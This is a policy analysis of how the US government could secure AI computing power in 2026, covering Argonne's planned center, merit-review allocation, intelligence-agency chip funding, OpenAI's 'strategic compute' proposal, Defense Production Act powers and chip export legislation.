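In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities how they could help build and use a center with 100,000 AI chips, the same number as Solstice. Nvidia had already signed on as the "anchor partner". The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The center may well be Solstice under a new name. If so, the Department of Energy announced the machine nine months before seeking most of the money for it.

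Argonne wanted to hear from organizations that might "use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve" capacity, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). So a frontier developer might be able to pay to reserve part of a federal lab's largest machine.

Private investors would also want the scientists' free share of computing time to be small, or want the government to pay for it. Suppose they put in $6 billion for all 100,000 chips and want it back over five years, or $1.2 billion a year. Running nonstop, the chips would provide 876 million chip-hours a year. If the investors sold every hour, they would have to charge about $1.37 for each to recover their money, before electricity, staff or profit. If scientists got half the hours free, the price of the rest would double to about $2.74.

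The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), which represents university computing centers, raised the related worry in its reply to Argonne that even an excellent machine would serve the country poorly if getting access to it were slow or opaque. "The onramp is the infrastructure," it wrote (CASC, 2026). The coalition's members would benefit from money for training and support staff, but they also know better than most how many researchers give up before they run anything.

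### Computing time by merit review

Scientists normally get time on the Energy Department's biggest open supercomputers by competing for it. The main competition, INCITE, runs once a year and awards up to 60% of the time on the largest machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Outside experts judge whether the research is important, and lab staff check whether the applicant's software can use thousands of chips at once. Another program awards time for work closer to the department's own priorities, and the lab directors hand out the rest, often for small trials.

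A company can apply to INCITE on the same terms as a university. The department generally gives free computing time to users who publish their results and charges the full cost to those who keep them secret. A frontier developer that applied would have to wait months for a decision on an amount of computing that is small by its standards.

The National Science Foundation started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024, under Biden's executive order, to give American researchers and teachers free access to computers, models and data. Companies can apply only if they are small and already hold a federal grant, which excludes the frontier developers. Several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have instead donated to it.

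No frontier developer seems to have trained one of its main models on computing time won through either program. The nearest case is Atomic Canyon, a startup that makes AI tools for the nuclear industry. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the startup trained its own model on the lab's Frontier supercomputer because it needed many chips to process its data repeatedly. Atomic Canyon is a good example of the companies these programs help, because it had a specialized problem that the lab's nuclear engineers understood and couldn't easily have bought a machine of that size.

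Genesis has its own competition for research funding. The department had picked 278 projects in July 2026 and had 297 by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* reported that the department chose them from more than 5,000 proposals, so fewer than 6% succeeded. Large teams had to include a private partner, and Wilkinson found more companies in the July awards than universities, national labs or nonprofits. A developer can join a team and supply the model, but the award goes to a research project, and the developer still has to find chips for its next training run elsewhere.

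Merit review lets applicants read the criteria and has someone other than the sponsor judge the proposals, though it is slow and reviewers tend to favor past winners. The department has published nothing comparable for the companies' share of Lux or Solstice. A company that pays for half a machine can fairly expect to decide what runs on that half. The department should still allocate the public half through a program like INCITE, and the contract should fix the size of that half so that a partner can't gradually take it over.

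### Nine billion dollars for the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies can't use Argonne's open machines for secret work. Their classified networks never connect to the internet, and they mostly run AI models on a separate cloud that Amazon built for them. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to get the agencies newer chips, current and former officials told the *New York Times* (published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*). Congress still had to approve the money, and the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner. There seems to be no public record of whether Congress has since provided the $9 billion.

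Officials described a shortage mainly of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and far more electricity than many older data centers can supply. The CIA and NSA couldn't test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those versions need these chips. Anthropic's Mythos runs better on Grace Blackwell but also works on the previous generation of chips.

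Hardware therefore helped decide which company's model the intelligence agencies used. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the NSA keep using Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, partly to work around the shortage. The contract the NSA and Anthropic were finalizing omitted the phrase "any lawful use" and barred the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. Anthropic got roughly the terms that another part of the Pentagon had refused, and it had more bargaining power because its rival's newest models wouldn't run. The intelligence agencies also minded the terms less because the law already restricts their spying on Americans.

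To get an idea of what $9 billion buys, suppose that a cabinet of 72 Grace Blackwell chips costs $3 million, a price that analysts have often quoted. If the agencies spent everything on cabinets, they could buy

$9 billion ÷ $3 million = 3,000 cabinets

or 216,000 chips, which would draw about half a gigawatt with their cooling. But chips without a building are useless, and officials told the *Times* that the money was partly for infrastructure. Argonne's estimate of at least $6 billion gives a better yardstick, if it covers all 100,000 chips. It works out at $60,000 or more for each chip with its share of the center. At that price $9 billion pays for up to 150,000 chips, and the $800 million for about 13,000, or five times as many as Venado has.

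The real numbers are probably lower, because a building for top-secret work needs guards, shielding and security-cleared construction workers. The agencies may also rent from Amazon instead of buying, which would leave them owning nothing when the money runs out after a few years. But 150,000 modern chips would be a very large increase for agencies that were short of them, though only a small fraction of the roughly four million that OpenAI's Portsmouth campus could run.

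More money would not have helped the agencies quickly, because Amazon and other providers would need a long time to build new classified data centers and can't easily convert commercial ones. The agencies could do some work on unclassified networks, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. Even when the data are public, a question about them can be secret, since a spy who sees it can learn what the CIA wants to know.

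### The roadmap in section 4(b)

Two weeks after the *Times* report, Trump ordered a plan to address the shortage in memorandum NSPM-11. Under Section 4(b), the president's science adviser and the budget director had 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to write a roadmap that would give every part of the military and intelligence community "adequate access to advanced computing resources". They had to work with the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director. The roadmap should include new high-security computing facilities and an AI "test range", presumably for testing AI systems before anyone depends on them.

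Putting the budget director in charge made sense, since a roadmap without money would achieve little. But section 4(b) provides no money, and both the facilities and the test range depend on Congress for funding. It also doesn't define "adequate" or set a rule for dividing the available computing power. If the NSA wants 100,000 chips to search for software flaws, the CIA wants 80,000 to translate intercepted calls, and the government has 150,000, somebody has to decide which job takes priority.

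Sharing one large facility would help the agencies a little. They are busy at different times, so it could serve them with fewer chips than several small ones would need. Section 4(f) orders the agencies to set up exchanges for data and models, which would be easier on shared machines. But intelligence agencies keep secrets from each other for good reasons, and a single facility would be a very valuable target for foreign spies. A power failure there could also affect all the agencies at once.

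The White House does not seem to have published the roadmap by early December. It may have finished a secret version, since section 4(b) doesn't require publication. Its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, names AI and "future computing technologies" among its priorities, but Congress required that strategy under a different law, and it isn't a plan for buying computers. Officials have a good reason to hide the location and design of secure facilities, but they could still publish the total cost and say who settles disputes between agencies. Congress would need to know both before paying.

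New government facilities would make the agencies less dependent on Amazon, but not on Nvidia or the developers.

### OpenAI's proposal for "strategic compute"

On May 26, four days after the *Times* report, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both houses of Congress. He asked them to treat the shortage as a lasting problem that a single funding request wouldn't solve. OpenAI's letter (Lehane, 2026) calls for "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff reserved for running advanced AI for the government. Lehane wrote that it should be "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". He gave no size or cost and proposed no particular law.

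Lehane's model was the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which Congress created in 1975 after an oil embargo caused shortages. The government stores crude oil in salt caverns on the Gulf Coast and sells it when supplies fail. Lehane acknowledged differences but thought the comparison was instructive because both reserves would protect the country from losing something it can't do without.

The comparison with an oil reserve is weakest on storage. Oil stored in the 1980s is still usable, but Nvidia releases a better chip about every year. If the government held $9 billion worth of chips and replaced them every five years, it would spend an average of $1.8 billion a year to keep the reserve up to date. Unused computing time also can't be saved for later the way unused oil can.

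Chips are also less interchangeable than oil. Lehane's example of strategic compute was Venado, which let Los Alamos run o3 because the machine was already there. But Venado has Grace Hopper chips, the generation before Grace Blackwell. If the newest versions of ChatGPT need Grace Blackwell, as officials told the *Times*, the machine Lehane praised probably couldn't run them a year later. His word "refreshable" partly addresses this problem, but it also implies that the government would have to keep buying new chips.

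A better version of the idea would let scientists use the chips on ordinary days and give way in an emergency. Los Alamos once did something similar when it moved its Venado supercomputer from open research to classified work. But the move took months, and a machine that has held nuclear secrets can't easily return to open research.

The government could also copy the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit planes to the military for crises in exchange for peacetime government business. Cloud companies could commit chips on the same terms, and they would regularly replace those chips for their other customers anyway. This would work for tasks such as scanning public software for flaws. It wouldn't help much with secret work, because classified data centers are physically separate and companies can't quickly convert commercial ones. The president also has legal powers to prioritize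 government orders for chips, but secret work would still require secure data centers to house them.

OpenAI would gain from the spending. The intelligence agencies couldn't run its newest models without new chips, and it didn't yet have a contract with the NSA, which was already using an Anthropic model that could run on older chips. Buying Grace Blackwell chips would remove one obstacle to a sale. Lehane also used the letter to advertise two OpenAI cybersecurity programs. OpenAI's interest is a reason to check his claims, but the main one is fairly well supported, because government officials had described the same shortage before he wrote. Those officials, most of them anonymous, wanted a larger budget, so they weren't neutral either. The reserve would also help other developers, as long as Congress didn't let one company choose the hardware to suit its own models.

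Lehane's best argument is that developers bring out better models every few months, so a government that orders computers only after it has seen a useful model will get them long after the model is out of date. As a made-up example, suppose a secure data center takes three years to build and its chips take six months to arrive. An agency that already has an empty building with enough power and cooling waits six months, instead of the three years it would wait if it started from nothing.

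So most of the time saved comes from the building, which also keeps its value much longer than the chips do. This suggests that Congress should pay for secure sites early, with more electricity and cooling than today's chips need, and buy the chips as late as it can. Many of the agencies' existing data centers couldn't take Grace Blackwell, which shows why the spare capacity matters. This kind of reserve would also be much cheaper to maintain than the one Lehane's comparison suggests. The government would also have to speed up its own approvals. At Los Alamos, it took seven months to get o3 running even though the building and the chips were ready.

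## Legal powers over scarce chips and computing

A secure government data center is useful only if the government can get chips for it. In 2026, factories worldwide couldn't make enough chips, and private sellers mostly decided which buyers went without. The president can already have government orders filled first under the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Congress has also considered giving American buyers first claim on chips that would otherwise go to China.

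### Why chips ran short

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the national security think tank CNAS, found that chip production had become the tightest limit on new AI computing. In 2024 and 2025, the usual limit had been electricity. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure.

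Nvidia and Google design AI chips but don't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and in November 2025 its chief executive said demand was roughly three times what it could produce. TSMC has since run its 3-nanometer production lines, which make the newest AI chips, at or above planned capacity, partly by putting off maintenance. Customers have booked its next generation of lines through 2028. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for more capacity and didn't get it.

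Memory is also scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three or four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Only three large companies make it, and some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022 because they remembered building too much after the pandemic. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so they can't quickly increase supply.

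Much of this evidence comes from executives, who gain if customers think they must order early. Rental prices are better evidence. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier, although older chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. CNAS expected the shortage to last at least through the end of 2026. TSMC's chief executive said supply could meet demand in 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage might last until 2030.

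In a shortage, sellers sometimes favor reliable customers over the highest bidder, as TSMC did when it reserved capacity for customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. University researchers are in a weaker position because they have neither a long record of large orders nor much money. CNAS calculated that private companies were investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar Congress gave the National AI Research Resource in 2026.

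### Two powers in the Defense Production Act

Title I of the act gives the president two powers over private business, both set out in section 4511 of title 50 of the US Code.

The first power lets the president require a company to fill a contract that promotes the national defense before its other contracts. An agency uses this power by marking its order with a priority rating. According to NDIA, a defense industry association, the Commerce Department has delegated this authority to the Pentagon for industrial goods. The Pentagon uses two ratings, DO and DX. Orders with either rating go ahead of commercial orders, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders.

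A company generally has to accept a rated order, and it can't charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order, according to the rule quoted in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets a company refuse if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or orders something the company doesn't supply, but the Commerce Department can override these exceptions.

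The second power, allocation, lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires companies to comply with every allocation order unless an exception applies. The government used this power during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories, but presidents have barely used it since.

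The president must make two further findings before using either power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The official text on GovInfo also requires him to find that defense needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

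Both powers are in force but will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them again. They were due to expire on September 30, but a stopgap spending bill moved the date (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that the Defense Production Act lapsed in October and November 2025 after Congress missed an earlier deadline.

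During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. They can arguably still place rated orders under some contracts they have already signed, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone. An agency that expects to need chips therefore has a reason to sign a broad rated contract before a lapse begins.

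A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act for five years (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The draft would also limit the president's control over the general civilian distribution of a material to one year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The president could extend that control by up to 180 days if he personally told Congress that the extension was essential. The limit would matter for chips because the shortage could easily last longer.

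### Chips for an agency

Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order for 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia ships 100,000 a month (both numbers are invented). The order takes up about three days of Nvidia's output, so the customers behind it wait about three days longer. The Pentagon still pays the normal price.

This order has a firm legal basis because Nvidia already sells the chips and the government regularly uses priority ratings to buy equipment, software and computer services. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, called this power "well established".

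The president's authority under the Defense Production Act is less certain if the chips aren't for defense. Dodge (2024) argued in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that the president could use the act to get chips for a government cloud that would serve public research as well as defense. He pointed out that the act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that Biden used Title I for baby formula in 2022. Trump has also interpreted the act broadly. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), in October he announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which pays for production. A court might still question whether a cloud for university biologists promotes national defense.

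The text of Title I requires the two findings about scarcity and hardship only when the president controls a material's general distribution in the civilian market, though Dodge thought any use of Title I required them. One order for 10,000 chips probably wouldn't amount to such control, but an order for half of Nvidia's output might.

A priority rating also doesn't provide any funding. Dodge suggested using the act's fund, which generally can't hold more than $750 million, excluding the current year's appropriations. Argonne's plans imply a price of roughly $60,000 per chip, including its share of a data center. At that price, $750 million would pay for about 12,500 chips.

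A priority rating also can't increase the supply of chips. An American order can change which customers Nvidia serves first, but it can't compel a factory in Taiwan to make more chips. TSMC's first plant in Arizona is subject to American law, but it makes 4-nanometer chips, a generation behind the scarcest ones.

### Cloud capacity for an agency

An agency could also place a rated order with a cloud company for the use of 10,000 chips. The legal basis is fairly strong if the company already rents out that kind of capacity. The act covers services as well as goods, and Rozenshtein thought an agency could use a rating to get priority access to Claude. A rated order could have addressed the White House's concern in April about capacity for Mythos without denying anyone access.

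A busy cloud company has no spare chips, so to fill a government order it would have to take capacity from customers who are using it, perhaps in the middle of a training run. The act protects the company from liability for damages if the order makes it break other contracts, so the displaced customers would probably bear the loss.

The agency's legal position is weaker if it wants something the company doesn't sell. A company that runs only ordinary data centers could refuse an order for top-secret computing because it doesn't supply that service. The Commerce Department could direct it to accept the order anyway, but the company still couldn't have a building ready for classified work by the delivery date.

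### Chips moved from one developer to another

Suppose the president orders Nvidia to send xAI 50,000 chips that Anthropic has ordered. No agency is buying the chips, so a priority rating doesn't fit well and he would have to rely on the allocation power. This is legally by far the weakest of the three orders, although the statute is worded broadly enough to give the government a serious argument.

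Courts have had few chances to rule on how far the allocation power goes. Under the major questions doctrine, they look for clear wording from Congress before accepting that the executive has a vast power. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in 2026 against Trump's emergency tariffs. The president would also have to explain why national defense requires xAI to have the chips. If Anthropic had recently criticized him, the company could argue that he was punishing it for its speech, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done.

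An order aimed at one developer might not require the two findings, because it wouldn't control the general distribution of chips. A rationing scheme that covered every developer would require them, but it would be easier to defend as fair.

The government's legal position also depends on whether Nvidia has delivered the chips. Taking them out of Anthropic's data center would look like requisition, the seizure of private property, and Congress let the act's requisition power expire in 1953. The government could answer that it was only allocating the use of a "facility", which the statute mentions. It might then owe Anthropic compensation under the Constitution.

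The government can also help a favored developer less conspicuously by giving it a rated contract. The developer generally passes the rating on to its suppliers when it orders what it needs to fill that contract. If the Pentagon gave xAI a rated contract to run models for the military, xAI might get the chips for that work ahead of Anthropic. A rated contract is much safer legally than an allocation order, as long as xAI doesn't use the rating to get chips for its ordinary business.

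Officials might not need a formal order to influence who gets chips. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes a scenario in which the government presses chip suppliers to rearrange deliveries in favor of compliant companies. This is a thought experiment, and there is no public evidence that it has happened. But Nvidia needs export licenses from the Commerce Department, so it would have a reason to cooperate, and a developer whose chips arrived two months late would find it hard to prove why.

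### Could the act force a developer to supply a model?

In February 2026 lawyers disagreed about whether the act could make Anthropic provide Claude without its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Rozenshtein distinguished two demands. In the milder one, the government takes the existing model and removes only the contract's restrictions. The government can argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the weights are the same. Anthropic can reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power, which lets the president set "conditions", arguably favored the government.

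The rules on rated orders favor Anthropic more, because they don't entitle the government to better terms than other customers get. But Commerce can override a supplier's right to refuse an order, so Anthropic couldn't rely on that right for long.

The harsher demand would require Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove refusals learned in training. This looks much more like ordering a new product. Some agencies think the act allows such orders, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argued that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

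The FBI faced a similar problem in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because the law the FBI relied on is much vaguer. But Anthropic could also argue that how it trains a model is a form of speech, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled that question.

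Bullock expected a developer in this position to obey under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, because disobeying can be a crime. A developer might prefer to give in before that. Baker observed that simply having a power can give the government enough "leverage to achieve a result through consultation". Hegseth never gave the order, so no court has ruled on either demand.

Winning in court might not get the government what it wants. In jhallard's scenario, the developer delivers the retrained model late, a few senior researchers resign, investors get nervous, and the company falls behind its rivals. The details are invented, and many engineers would willingly work on military models. But a model the government obtained by force would be out of date within months, and the government would then need the same unwilling staff to build the next one.

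### The GAIN AI Act

The Defense Production Act puts the government first, while the GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers in general ahead of buyers in China and certain other countries. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and the Congressional Record (2025) printed the text on September 2.

A company that wanted to export advanced AI chips to one of these countries would have had to take the following steps before applying for a license:

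1. Publish the price, quantity and other terms of the planned sale where American buyers could see them.
2. Give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms.
3. Sell to those buyers first.
4. Certify that no American orders for the same or comparable chips were waiting, that the export wouldn't foreseeably create such a backlog or reduce production for Americans, and that foreign buyers weren't getting a better deal.

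If the company couldn't certify all this, Commerce would have had to refuse the license. Suppose Nvidia offers 10,000 chips to a Chinese company. A startup asks for 500 and two universities ask for 100 each, so they get 700 and 9,300 remain for China. But if other American customers are still waiting for comparable chips, Nvidia can't sign the certificate and can't export any of the 9,300. During a shortage, the fourth step would therefore have been close to a ban, depending on how Commerce defined a backlog.

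The Senate passed its defense bill, including the amendment, by 77 to 20 in October 2025, MeriTalk reported. The House version didn't include it, and Congress left it out of the final law that December. The White House had opposed the amendment, and David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it because it conflicted with the administration's plan to sell American chips around the world, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

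Senator Elizabeth Warren said that American startups and small businesses shouldn't have to wait behind China's technology giants (Senate Banking Committee, *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*). Senator Jim Banks made the same case with more emphasis on foreign adversaries (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders*, 2025). The bill would have helped startups that had money but couldn't get chips, but not universities that couldn't afford Nvidia's price.

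Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the bill would solve a problem that didn't exist. But CNAS reported that when sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China stalled in March 2026, the company moved manufacturing capacity to newer chips that OpenAI, Google and other American firms had ordered. So at least in a shortage, making chips for China can leave fewer for American buyers.

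Other objections are stronger. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared the bill to Biden's Diffusion Rule, which set earlier worldwide limits on chip exports, and objected that the bill covered even older chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counted about two dozen affected countries. Foreign customers who can't rely on delivery dates may buy from a Chinese supplier instead and stay with it after the shortage ends. The waiting period would have added three weeks to every covered sale, even when American buyers had all the chips they wanted.

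### What came after it

A month after Congress dropped the bill, Commerce adopted part of it by regulation. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Commerce has considered exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case since January 15, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

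American buyers get no public notice and no right of first refusal under this rule, so they can't easily challenge an exporter's claim that nobody is waiting. The rule also allows exports of far more powerful chips than Banks and Warren wanted. Their amendment urged Commerce to refuse exports of chips that scored 4,800 or more on a standard measure of processing power, while the rule covers chips that score up to 21,000.

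Banks then tried a simpler approach with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban the sale of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Warren and four other senators cosponsored the bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), lawmakers added it to the 2027 defense bill in July, and Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions.

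The lobbying seems to have failed so far. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on December 3 to attach this and two other export bills to the defense package. Congress still had to pass the package. A ban is easier to enforce than a right of first refusal because nobody has to measure a backlog, but it would continue to block sales if the shortage ended early.

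### Who decides, and by what test

| Power | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for an order | Commerce, or an agency with delegated authority, such as the Pentagon | The order promotes national defense |
| Allocation | The president, or officials he authorizes | National defense, plus two findings before controlling general civilian distribution |
| GAIN AI Act (not passed) | Commerce | American buyers had first refusal, none were waiting and foreigners got no better deal |
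| January 2026 export rule | Commerce and other reviewing agencies | No delay to American orders, a 50% cap and security checks |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (pending) | Congress, by setting a ban | The chip's power and its destination |

CNAS wants the government to ensure that every chip goes to its "highest-value use", but none of these tests includes a way to compare two American uses. If Anthropic and a cancer laboratory had both requested the same 500 chips under the GAIN AI Act, Commerce would have needed a procedure for handling both requests. The bill directed Commerce to write one, but specified only that the procedure should let buyers combine small requests to match the full quantity on offer. Commerce could have chosen a lottery, first come first served, or a judgment about whose work mattered more.
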